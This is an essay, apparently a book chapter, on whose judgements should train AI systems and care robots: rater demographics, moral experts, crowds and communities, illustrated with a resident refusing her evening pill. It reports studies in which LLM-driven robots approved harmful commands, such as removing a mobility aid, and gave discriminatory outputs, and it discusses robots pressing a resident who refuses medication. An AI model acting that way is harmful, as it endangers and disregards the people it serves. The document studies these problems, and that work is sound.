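There is little good evidence that a language model can stand in for 88-year-olds, though developers may want to use one because recruiting people of that age is slow and expensive. In PRISM-X, people gave an average of 52 points to models that had received only their demographic details and 65 to the model that had learned from their ratings. Part of this gap arose because the first kind wrote shorter answers. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. When they showed it the participant's own conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and the participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

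Using AI judges to stand in for people may work worst for minority groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told AI judges to answer as a member of a given group. With models that had only been pre-trained, this moved the judgements closer to that group's own, whichever group it was. With models also trained to follow instructions, it made the judgements more accurate for majority groups but less accurate for minority ones, mostly on questions of what is offensive. The instruction-trained models seemed to reproduce a stereotype of the group. Almost every AI rater in commercial use is instruction-trained.

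Fine-tuning for a national culture doesn't reliably help either. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models fine-tuned for German or Mexican culture with the originals on how well they represented different demographic groups. German fine-tuning improved representation in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%. Mexican fine-tuning did about the same. Even among Germans, the German version improved on the original in only 18 of 48 comparisons.

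### Raters can only teach what they get to choose

The raters in the pill example could choose only between the options they saw, however diverse the raters were. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) showed how alike such options can be. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and, for each one, chose between four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. For example, one answer to a grieving person might appeal to faith, while another might say that healing takes time.

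The researchers placed the choices on two scales that other social scientists had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. People in every country varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expression ends of the scales, where they matched only 41% of the human scores. When a model gave four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer.

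Zhang and colleagues then tried to teach models each of the four kinds of value, replacing human raters with an AI judge that always favoured the value they were trying to teach. Training on the judge's choices among PRISM's original answers barely changed the models. The fine-tuned versions beat the originals about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. The researchers then asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", and had the judge choose among those instead. Versions trained on the new choices beat the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons.

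This experiment weakens PRISM as evidence about what diverse raters can achieve. It also suggests that some effects in this field are small because the options were too similar. All the answers that Ali and colleagues showed their raters came from one model, so a wider choice might have revealed larger differences between the groups. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues generated most of the answers in their Community Alignment dataset as deliberately contrasting sets. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

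### How far apart people are on moral questions

Several studies have compared ratings without training a system on them, and they generally find that ratings depend more on the item than on the rater. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that when people labelled tweets as sexist or not, differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation, while raters' demographics and unexplained variation together made up the other 8%. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports generally small links between raters' backgrounds and how they labelled election posts, though it had only 34 raters. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how particular individuals respond to particular items, which demographic labels would miss.

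However, an average can hide large differences between groups of raters. In the same study of sexist tweets, the odds of a Black rater labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White rater. Both findings can be true if most tweets are easy to classify and raters disagree about the rest. A resident refusing her pill is more like the difficult tweets, so average figures probably understate how much the choice of raters would matter in that case.

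The Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, is the largest collection of moral preferences about a robot. Visitors to a website made about 40 million decisions, from 233 countries and territories, about whom a self-driving car should spare when it was bound to kill somebody. In general, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. The difference was mainly in the strength of the preference, and a robot that always chooses the more popular option would behave differently only where support for sparing the young fell below half.

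The experiment recorded people's choices, but nobody trained a car on them. The visitors were volunteers, not a representative sample of their countries. The dilemmas also differ from real driving, where a car can't predict with certainty who will die, rarely has exactly two options, and can usually slow down long before the choice arises. The data are good evidence that moral preferences vary between countries, but poor guidance on how a robot should behave in any of them. A care robot's developer would learn more from asking the residents of one home what the robot should do when they refuse something.

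### What the model has learned before the raters arrive

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Models that had learned from human feedback leaned further towards liberal and well-educated Americans than models that hadn't, which supports the view that raters give a model its outlook. Zhang and colleagues' survey supports the general point that models favour some people's values over others'. But Santurkar and colleagues compared finished models and didn't vary who the raters were, so their study couldn't establish that the raters caused the difference.

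Later work attributes more of the result to causes other than the choice of trainers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of Llama and Qwen models throughout their training and asked each copy 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. The models learned first from example answers, the text equivalent of demonstrations, and then from preference comparisons. The examples caused most of the change in the models' answers. One set, taken from real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in a Llama model, nearly all of it in the first tenth of that stage. Another set, written by a model and intended only to teach instruction-following, left neutrality about where it was and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

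Standard preference data then changed these opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, but that is a little too strong, since two of their three algorithms still raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. Their explanation, similar to Zhang's, is that the better and worse answers in the usual datasets differ mostly in style and hardly at all in position. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite positions, one algorithm raised support for immigration by 53 points, while another, which penalises departing from what the model has already learned, left it unchanged.

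Robots also learn from examples. If these results carry over to them, the demonstrators, such as the young people in Wuhan and California who record demonstrations with cups of coffee all day, could influence a robot's conduct more than the raters who come after them. This is a guess based on text models, and a robot's examples are movements, which may convey opinions less readily than sentences do.

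Other influences come from pre-training, when a language model learns from a large amount of text before anyone rates its answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models that developers had built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. Even in a pair that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

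To separate the raters' influence from the base model's, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on each base with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed as training went on. It largely disappeared with about 100,000 comparisons or more, but a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. PRISM contains about 27,000 comparisons, and a single care home could never collect close to 100,000. The tests used mostly one-word answers, so they measure a model's leanings better than its conduct.

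The same paper gives the standard formula for how prior learning and ratings combine:

P(after training) ∝ P(before training) × exp(β × r)

Here r is the behaviour's score from the reward model, and β is a number that the developer sets. A larger β gives the ratings more weight. Suppose a robot's language model would press the resident on nine evenings out of ten before any rating, and the raters, like the 60% pool, then score accepting her refusal 0.24 higher than pressing her. With β at 1, the robot accepts on about 12% of evenings. If the 40% pool does the rating instead, it accepts on about 8%. With β at 10, the figures are about 55% and 1%. Changing the raters therefore makes a difference of 4 percentage points when β is 1 and 54 when it is 10, and the raters would not know which value the developer had chosen.

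### Written principles and the wording of the question

A company's written principles can also compete with its raters for influence over a model, and they seem to matter most for questions like the one the pill raises. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten language models on medical dilemmas under four constitutions. It scored the answers on four traditional principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's autonomy, and justice. Scores for doing good were already high and barely changed, while those for autonomy and justice started lower and changed most. Whoever writes the constitution may therefore have little influence over the weight a model gives to the resident's health, but a good deal over whether it lets her refuse the pill.

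The way a developer questions raters may also matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people readily endorse abstract principles such as "respect autonomy" without having thought about them, so different procedures could produce different constitutions from the same people. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and PRISM-X offers some evidence against its most pessimistic reading. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with your own earlier statement. A more informative test would be to ask half the raters whether the robot should respect a refusal and the other half whether it should let a resident go without her medicine.

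None of these experiments varied all the influences together. Ali and colleagues varied the raters, the scale and the algorithm, and the effects of rater group held across seven base models, so pre-training doesn't simply cancel out the raters' influence. Christian and colleagues varied the base model and the data but not the people who supplied the data. A direct comparison would require two groups of raters, two sets of instructions and two constitutions, all tested on the same model, and nobody seems to have done this. On the present evidence, the choice of raters has a modest effect in ordinary cases. It could have a large effect where opinion is almost evenly divided, the options differ clearly and the developer gives the ratings a lot of weight.

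### From text models to robots

Robots can inherit a language model's prejudices. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave several leading language models decisions that a robot might face, such as how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show and how to help around the house. They varied the person's race, disability, nationality, religion and other characteristics. The outputs labelled "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people, and "gypsy" people but not "European" people. Models also accepted harmful instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid. Lindahl (2025) reports for Carnegie Mellon University that every model failed and that each approved at least one command that could lead to serious harm. The researchers want independent safety certification like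 that in aviation or medicine, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*.

The failure rates come from text outputs about robot tasks, produced by models that are now at least two years old, so they may not apply to current robots. Still, a robot that treats a mute resident as less trustworthy could plausibly be slower to believe her when she shakes her head at the pill.

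The study doesn't show whether raters, instructions or pre-training produced the prejudice, because the researchers didn't vary any of them. Earlier work by Hundt and colleagues, which Azeem and colleagues summarise, is more suggestive. Hundt's team tested a robot algorithm that used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that it picked women as doctors significantly less often than men. CLIP learned from captioned internet images, without hired raters, so better raters couldn't have prevented that bias, though they might have noticed it and helped to correct it.

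Research on how people want robots to move gives some reassurance that the result doesn't depend heavily on who is recruited. In a web experiment reported in *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024), 930 people judged an industrial robot's speed, smoothness, rotation, range of movement and direction of approach. Age, gender and other characteristics had some influence, but for most kinds of movement they didn't change which option the majority preferred. A developer who followed the majority would have built much the same robot from almost any of these groups. But the participants were watching a factory machine, and the finding may not apply to robots that handle people, such as one that lifts a patient out of bed.

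Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to a training experiment in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They taught simulated robots to move in ways that different users preferred. One shared policy tends to neglect minority preferences, while a separate policy for every user has too little data and is hard to check before the robot is deployed. Their method groups users with similar preferences and trains one policy for each group. When feedback was sparse and noisy, it did better than the shared policy on all three measures of overall benefit to users, and it also beat the individual policies. Grouping users by preference rather than demographics makes sense if individual differences matter more than demographic ones.

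Kim and colleagues' robots were learning how to move, and no published experiment seems to have trained a robot, real or simulated, on different social groups' moral judgements and compared the resulting behaviour. Such an experiment wouldn't be especially difficult to run. Residents, nurses and online workers could each rate the same simulated refusals, with the same instructions and a real choice between pressing, waiting and calling for help. The researchers would train one robot on each group's ratings, then count how often each robot kept pressing. Until somebody does this, a developer who says that the choice of raters makes no difference to a care robot, or that it decides everything, is guessing.

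## Whether moral experts should do the training

If residents, nurses and online workers disagree about the evening pill, a developer might look for someone who judges such questions better than any of them. Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates because they study right and wrong professionally, and some already sit on hospital ethics committees or advise regulators. Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher who helped to program the pill robot, would give them a leading role. In *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics*, she told AI researchers that ethics is a long-studied field that goes far beyond laypeople's intuitions.

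Her proposal depends on moral expertise, a supposed ability to make or justify moral judgements better than most people. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether they have it, and a few researchers have tested them.

### The argument for philosophers

For much of the twentieth century, leading moral philosophers denied having moral expertise. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false, and he thought people were mistaken to look to moral philosophers for guidance. C. D. Broad wrote that philosophers had no information about right and wrong that the general public lacked.

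Peter Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, disagreed with both. He granted that honesty is often simple for anyone who cares about it, but pointed out that duties can clash. If a wealthy man overpays you, caring about doing right doesn't settle whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief. Unless your society's moral code is perfect and undisputed, you have to think the question out. To decide whether to eat meat, for instance, you would need to learn how much animals can suffer and how farmers treat them, combine this with your moral views, and allow for the bias that comes from liking meat. Singer concluded that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time to gather information and think, will reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

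The pill is the sort of clash Singer had in mind, though he wasn't writing about robots, and a kind rater who hasn't thought it through could easily train a robot to nag. But his argument favours philosophers less clearly than it first seems to. If the developer paid for a rater to spend an hour on each case instead of twenty seconds, that rater would gain some of the philosopher's advantage. A night nurse also has far more information than a philosopher about what happens when a resident misses a dose.

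That leaves practice in argument. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) looked back on his career and described much of his work as showing people that their moral beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn someone who fails to save a child abroad for a similar sum. Singer acknowledged that a person can avoid the conclusion that both are wrong by giving up the belief about the pond.

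This skill is useful to anyone who writes principles for robots. A philosopher would probably notice the conflict between choice and safety in the machine-written constitution described earlier, but noticing it doesn't determine which principle should take priority.

### The argument against

In one of the best-known replies, the philosopher David Archard rejected several common objections to moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree too much and that nobody can identify the experts. He still doubted philosophers' moral expertise because he thought that even a fully developed moral theory rests on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers might be better at developing those precepts into a full set of judgements, but Archard thought they shouldn't want other people to defer to them, because deference is hard to reconcile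 with personal autonomy and democracy. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejected his main argument.

Archard's point is convincing for simple cases. Nobody needs a philosopher to tell them that a robot mustn't force a pill into someone's mouth. The point is less convincing when two precepts conflict. It's common sense to respect the resident's wishes and to look after her, but people who accept both precepts still disagree about the third reminder. A theory based on common knowledge can also add to it. A grammarian's theory has to fit the way ordinary people speak. She may notice patterns that they miss, although this doesn't make her a better speaker.

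The objections that Archard dismissed are more serious for a developer than for a philosopher. *Why moral expertise needs moral theory* argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If that is right, a developer would need to know which theory is correct before hiring anyone. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, might want the robot to press the resident, while a Kantian, who puts more weight on a person's own rational choices, might want it to stop. Both could have excellent references, but neither would have a record of being right about refusals that anyone could check the way they can check a chess player's results.

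The Andersons would avoid this problem by letting machines decide only where ethicists agree. They also expect people to agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other. This seems plausible, because a robot has no fatigue or career of its own to weigh against the resident's wishes. But it still has to weigh her health against her autonomy, and ethicists are likely to disagree about how to do that.

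### Judging, justifying and behaving

People who debate moral expertise often confuse three skills: judging particular cases, justifying those judgements, and behaving well. Different trainers need different skills. A rater mostly judges cases, while someone who writes principles has to justify choices and make them consistent. A demonstrator has to behave well because the robot copies her behaviour. Broad thought that moral theory helps people act rightly as little as the mathematics of a golf ball's flight helps them play golf. If he was right, that is a good reason not to hire a philosopher as a demonstrator, but it doesn't rule out hiring one to write principles.

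The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order in which philosophers read hypothetical cases influenced their judgements about as much as it influenced other people's. They then ran a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, to find out whether more specialised expertise or more time to think would reduce this effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

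Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, somebody flips a switch that sends the boxcar towards one person instead. In the other, somebody either pushes a person into its path or drops one there through a trapdoor. The share of participants who rated switching and pushing as equally good or bad was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when pushing came first. The order affected philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. Among professors who specialised in ethics, who saw either the push or the trapdoor, the share giving equal ratings rose from 26% when the switch came first to 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The difference between these two increases could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the order affected specialists less.

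Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all of them or none. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers took the gamble. When equivalent options described how many would die, 79% did. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Half the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question. They took roughly twice as long to answer, but order and wording affected them just as much.

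Some of this might be reasonable, since a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubted this explanation because, if it were right, the wording should have had the same effect in the second problem, but people's answers there moved closer to an even split.

Later work is slightly more favourable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing, again with written scenarios. Framing affected both groups overall. The effect looked smaller in philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Philosophers seemed to resist one kind, in which the question mentioned either the swimmers who would be saved from a shark or the fisherman who would be killed, though Horvath and Wiegmann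 acknowledged that readers might be sceptical of this result. They also found little sign that philosophers' judgements depended on whether they imagined themselves or someone else acting, a bias that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had reported.

These experiments don't show that philosophers judge worse than other people, and consistent judgements can still be wrong. But they remove one reason to pay more for a philosopher's ratings. Any rater who has just watched a robot force a pill into someone's mouth may find a third reminder quite mild. A developer would probably do better to shuffle the cases and word each one in several ways than to hire raters with doctorates.

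### Better arguments, similar conduct

There is better evidence that philosophers are skilled at justification. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems where the obvious answer is wrong. In another study, philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. It isn't clear how much of this skill comes from training, since people who already argue well may be more likely to choose philosophy.

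Someone who argues well can also defend a judgement that she formed for a poor reason. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases influenced which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. After one order, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means as worse than killing someone as a side effect. After the other order, 46% did. The larger study didn't reproduce this result (59% and 62%). It did find that philosophers' views on harming someone face to face depended on whether they had just read about the push or the trapdoor, and this effect didn't show up clearly in other academics. The influence on principles is therefore less certain than the influence on judgements of cases, but a developer still shouldn't let a philosopher who has looked at only one batch of examples write a robot's rules.

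Most of the evidence on ethicists' conduct comes from Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) reviews 18 of their measures, some from surveys and some from observed behaviour. Ethicists replied to 62% of emails that appeared to come from students, compared with 59% for other philosophers and 58% for professors in other fields. They left cups behind at conferences about as often as other philosophers. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. Averaged over the 17 measures that the researchers could combine, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

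Ethicists did hold stricter opinions. 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, as had 33% of the other philosophers. Surveys of professors in German-speaking countries and in mainland China also found little difference in conduct on most issues. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* objects that such studies can't answer that question.

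The main weakness of this research as a guide to robot training is the choice of behaviours measured. Schwitzgebel and Rust point out that they didn't examine whether ethicists use a gentler tone with their children. A care robot could learn such habits from a demonstrator, and data on library books are a poor guide to them. Nothing in the results suggests that an ethicist would hand over a pill more considerately than anyone else. However, an ethicist who eats beef while thinking it wrong could still write a good rule about refusals, because the robot would learn only from the rule.

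### A principle from ethicists' cases

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that makes good use of an ethicist's skill in argument. The ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then a series of cases, and says which action is better in each. She also names the features that matter, such as respect for autonomy, and gives each action a whole number for how far it satisfies or violates the duty attached to each feature. The program subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better one's, then looks for the most general principle that fits all of her verdicts and none of their opposites.

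The Andersons' worked example is a car that may take control from its driver. The table applies the same method to the pill, with invented numbers. Δh is how much better the chosen action prevents harm than the alternative does, and Δa is how much better it respects autonomy.

| What the resident refuses | Ethicist's choice | Δh | Δa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vitamin | accept | 0 | +2 |
| A heart drug | press | +4 | −2 |
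| A mild painkiller | accept | −1 | +2 |

The program begins with a principle so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum values of Δh and Δa until the principle no longer fits any reversed verdict. If a single set of minimums can't cover all the true verdicts, it adds an alternative set. From the vitamin and the heart drug, it could arrive at this:

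An action is preferable if (Δh ≥ −3 and Δa ≥ −1) or Δh ≥ 1.

This principle gives the right answer in both cases but doesn't settle the painkiller case. Pressing satisfies the second part because it prevents slightly more harm, while accepting satisfies the first because it respects autonomy and allows only slightly more harm. Once the ethicist enters her verdict on the painkiller, the program raises the final minimum from 1 to 2, and the principle then favours only accepting. If the harm at stake were two or three points, the principle would still favour both actions, and she would have to supply more cases. The person who chooses the cases and the numbers therefore decides how much harm it takes to override a refusal.

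The method has advantages over collecting votes. If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction. She then has to change a verdict, name a feature that distinguishes the cases, or score them on a finer scale. Developers can also trace each part of the principle to the cases that produced it, so a care home could explain to a resident's daughter why the robot stopped asking.

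To test GenEth's principles, the Andersons compared its answers with ethicists' answers to questions about similar dilemmas. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is a sensible check that the program had learned what ethicists think, but it can't show that nurses or residents would have given worse answers. If ethicists really differ about the cases in the other 17 questions, the Andersons' rule would bar a robot from deciding them.

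### Judgements from the crowd

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi on ordinary people's judgements instead. They compiled 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On unseen examples from the same collection, it gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a leading language model of the period without this training, scored 60.2%.

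"Correct" here means that Delphi matched the crowdworkers. Delphi's 92.8% and GenEth's 88% measure agreement with different people on different questions, so they can't show which system makes better moral judgments. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was inconsistent and showed pervasive biases. The public also found some of these faults through an online demonstration that had answered over four million queries.

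Zeerak Talat and colleagues audited Delphi and argued that a collection of people's opinions can't by itself establish what is right, yet Delphi's answers read as moral verdicts. They wanted machine ethics to focus on present and near-future uses of technology, with transparency, democratic values and clear accountability.

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, meaning that it predicts what people would say about a situation. They also present it as only half of a method they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought that ethics must sometimes change a theory to fit common judgements and sometimes reject a common judgement because it fails the requirements of justice. Delphi supplies the common judgements, and the requirements of justice would have to come from something else. The 2025 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* describes Delphi more narrowly, as predicting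 the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and lists limited cultural awareness among Delphi's failings.

That description is more accurate, and it answers much of the criticism of Delphi as a research project. But it wouldn't help much if a robot ran on Delphi. Suppose the robot predicts that most crowdworkers would approve of giving the resident a third reminder, and therefore gives one. The prediction may be purely descriptive, but the robot has used it as an instruction.

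GenEth drew on ethicists and Delphi on the public, but the two projects also asked people for different things. GenEth's ethicists identified the features behind each verdict, while Delphi learned mainly from the verdicts. *Moral AI in Medical Decision Making*, written for the BMJ, argues that training data for medical systems should consist of reasons instead of preferences. Crowdworkers and ethicists can each provide both reasons and verdicts, so someone would have to give both groups the same task to find out what the ethicists themselves contribute.

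### When the machine sounds wiser than the ethicist

A developer might hope to avoid the choice by using a language model as the expert. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher.

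The result shows that people liked the model's advice, but they may have done so for reasons unrelated to its moral quality, such as its tone, its thoroughness or, as PRISM-X suggests, its length. Also, a newspaper columnist writes to interest a wide readership, which isn't quite the same as advising one person.

Using popular ratings to identify experts has a more general problem. The ratings are evidence of expertise only if ordinary readers can reliably recognise better moral advice, and in that case they already have much of the skill that the expert is supposed to provide. The same applies when a human ethicist impresses people. Perceived quality still matters in a care home, because residents may ignore a robot whose explanations sound cold. But a robot that could use a thoughtful-sounding argument to persuade a resident to take her pill would need more checking, especially if the argument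 was bad.

### Nurses and social workers

Nurses and social workers have a different kind of claim. A night nurse may know that a resident's pill can safely wait until morning, that "later" from her usually means yes, and that a sudden refusal could be a sign of infection. A social worker may realise that a resident agrees to everything because she is afraid of losing her place in the home. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) uses the idea of tacit knowledge to reconsider whether moral philosophers are experts. A care home could go further and have experienced staff show the robot how to respond to a refusal, since no written rule is likely to capture everything they do.

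By Singer's standard, nurses have the information a moral expert needs but often lack the time to think. They would also be much better than philosophers at choosing cases for a program like GenEth. An ethicist might think of the vitamin and the heart drug, but a nurse would add the resident who has already had her pill, the one who can't swallow it, and the one who refuses only when her son is visiting.

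But experience of the work doesn't guarantee good judgement. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts, who assess risks for a living, were more susceptible to framing than college students. Nurses may be different, but a developer shouldn't assume so. Nurses also have interests of their own. A nurse who has to explain every missed dose, or who has twenty more residents to see, has reasons to want a robot that keeps asking. Her employer may also have taught her habits that suit the home better than the residents.

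People can also easily mistake medical authority for moral authority. A nurse or doctor can say how likely a missed dose is to cause harm, but medical training doesn't settle whether a competent adult may take that risk. The Andersons' robot blurred this distinction by relying on a physician's estimate of harm.

In the pill case, it is probably best to divide the work among experts. Nurses and social workers would choose the cases and supply the facts, experienced carers would provide the demonstrations, and a philosopher would look for contradictions. If a nurse wanted the robot to accept one resident's refusal but press another resident to take the pill, and the two cases had the same scores, the philosopher would ask her what the difference was. She might say that the second resident had been confused since the morning, and the robot would then need a rule about confusion. Or she might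 admit that the second resident is simply easier to persuade. The philosopher could tell her that this is a bad reason, but the resident could do so too, without any training in ethics.

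## The claims of communities, owners and the public

The resident's objection would count even if she argued badly, because she has to take the pill and live with the robot. This gives her standing, a claim to a say in how a robot behaves because it affects her. Standing and expertise are separate reasons for letting someone train a robot, and many people have only one of them. A pharmacologist who has never visited the home knows far more than she does about the drug, but he has no standing because the robot's behaviour doesn't affect him.

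A developer who hires an expert for her good judgement can reasonably drop her if she fails a test of it. A resident who fails the same test keeps her claim, because the robot still comes to her room every evening. Residents also keep their standing when someone else can predict their choices perfectly. A home that filled in its residents' ballot papers would take the decision away from them even if it guessed every vote correctly.

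Many people can claim standing because a care home's robot affects them, but they won't all want the same thing. A resident's daughter worries about missed doses, and the night nurse has to deal with whatever the robot reports. The home bought the robot, and taxpayers, some of whom will be residents one day, may be funding it.

### The community where the robot works

Malle, the psychologist behind the norm-learning game, compared a robot to a newborn child in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), and said it should learn "obviously, the norms of its community". His reasoning was partly practical, since norms make people predictable to each other, and a robot that knows them can anticipate what people will do and fit in. A robot also has to function in fewer settings than a child. Given time, an elder-care robot can learn how to behave in a home for old people, and it doesn't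 need to know how to behave in a kindergarten.

Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist who has worked with Malle on norms, has a similar view. He told Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024) that people should speak of aligning machines with norms instead of values, since machines have no values. As an example of the difference, he said that holding an open umbrella over his head in a meeting would clearly break a norm without violating anyone's values.

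This works well for umbrellas and for knocking on bedroom doors. The comparison with a newborn is weaker, because a child raised to think that old people should do as they're told may reject the idea at fifteen, but a robot that has learned it will keep acting on it until somebody retrains it.

In 2023, the philosophers Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert made the fullest case against relying on community norms. Their basic objection is that people follow norms because others expect them to, which doesn't make the norms good. Most white Americans once supported racial segregation and the norms that upheld it. A robot that learned its community's norms at that time would have enforced those norms.

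Coggins and Steinert also argued that each of the obvious ways of choosing norms has a problem. If experts or selected stakeholders draw up the list, the robot may impose on its users what somebody else thinks is good for them. One of their examples is a medical robot that tells people to lose weight without consulting them. If the users vote instead, 51% can decide how the robot treats the other 49%. And if the developer asks people which norms they support, some will name norms they privately dislike, because they believe everybody else approves of them.

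Social scientists call this last problem pluralistic ignorance. In a study of American students that Coggins and Steinert cite, many respondents disliked heavy drinking but thought few others did, and joined in to keep their friends. Night nurses on a ward could make the same mistake. Each might feel uneasy about offering a pill three times, yet believe that her colleagues expect her to get the patient to take it, so all of them would teach the robot to pressure patients.

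Malle's notation would record that norm correctly and still mislead the developer, because it covers a norm's force and prevalence but not whether people want the norm. A developer could find out by asking each nurse privately what she thinks the robot should do and what she expects her colleagues to answer. If most of them want the robot to stop after one refusal but expect the others to disagree, the ward has a norm that most of its nurses don't want.

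Norms also change, sometimes within weeks, as handshakes did in the Covid-19 pandemic. A robot that updates slowly will perpetuate old norms, but updating quickly risks treating a few people's lapses as a new norm. Coggins and Steinert add that robots can themselves change norms. Suppose the pill robot asks three times every evening for a year. New staff and residents may come to see three requests as normal, and a survey would then show that the robot was following its community's norms.

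Coggins and Steinert didn't want researchers to give up on such robots. They recommended regular updates, discussions in which users can say which norms they really endorse, and efforts to include marginalised groups.

Scheutz's approach in the Tufts Now interview answers part of their case, although he wasn't replying to them. He would start with the law and broad principles such as "don't kill, don't steal, be polite", then adapt these to the culture and circumstances and pick up the local norms. The community would therefore decide only what the law and the principles left open. This is an improvement because it would stop a robot from learning a ward's illegal habits. It helps less when the law has the same fault as the community, as it did under segregation. A robot also couldn't work out from "be polite" whether it may make a third polite request.

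Someone also has to decide who belongs to the community. A care home has residents who are there all day, staff who leave after their shift and relatives who visit. Nurses are easier to interview than residents who are ill or tired, so a developer in a hurry could easily record only the nurses' norms and treat them as those of the whole home.

### The owner or user

Jason Millar, who teaches robot ethics, would leave some choices to the person using the machine. His example in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) is a self-driving car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar argued that this question has no right answer, and that for the passenger it amounts to an end-of-life decision. In medicine, the patient makes such decisions, including whether to have chemotherapy, even if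 the doctor knows more about the treatment. A designer who fixed the car's response would be making the decision for the passenger, which a doctor may not do for a patient.

He didn't want cars to ask about everything. Doctors seek explicit consent in proportion to what is at stake, and he thought designers could do the same.

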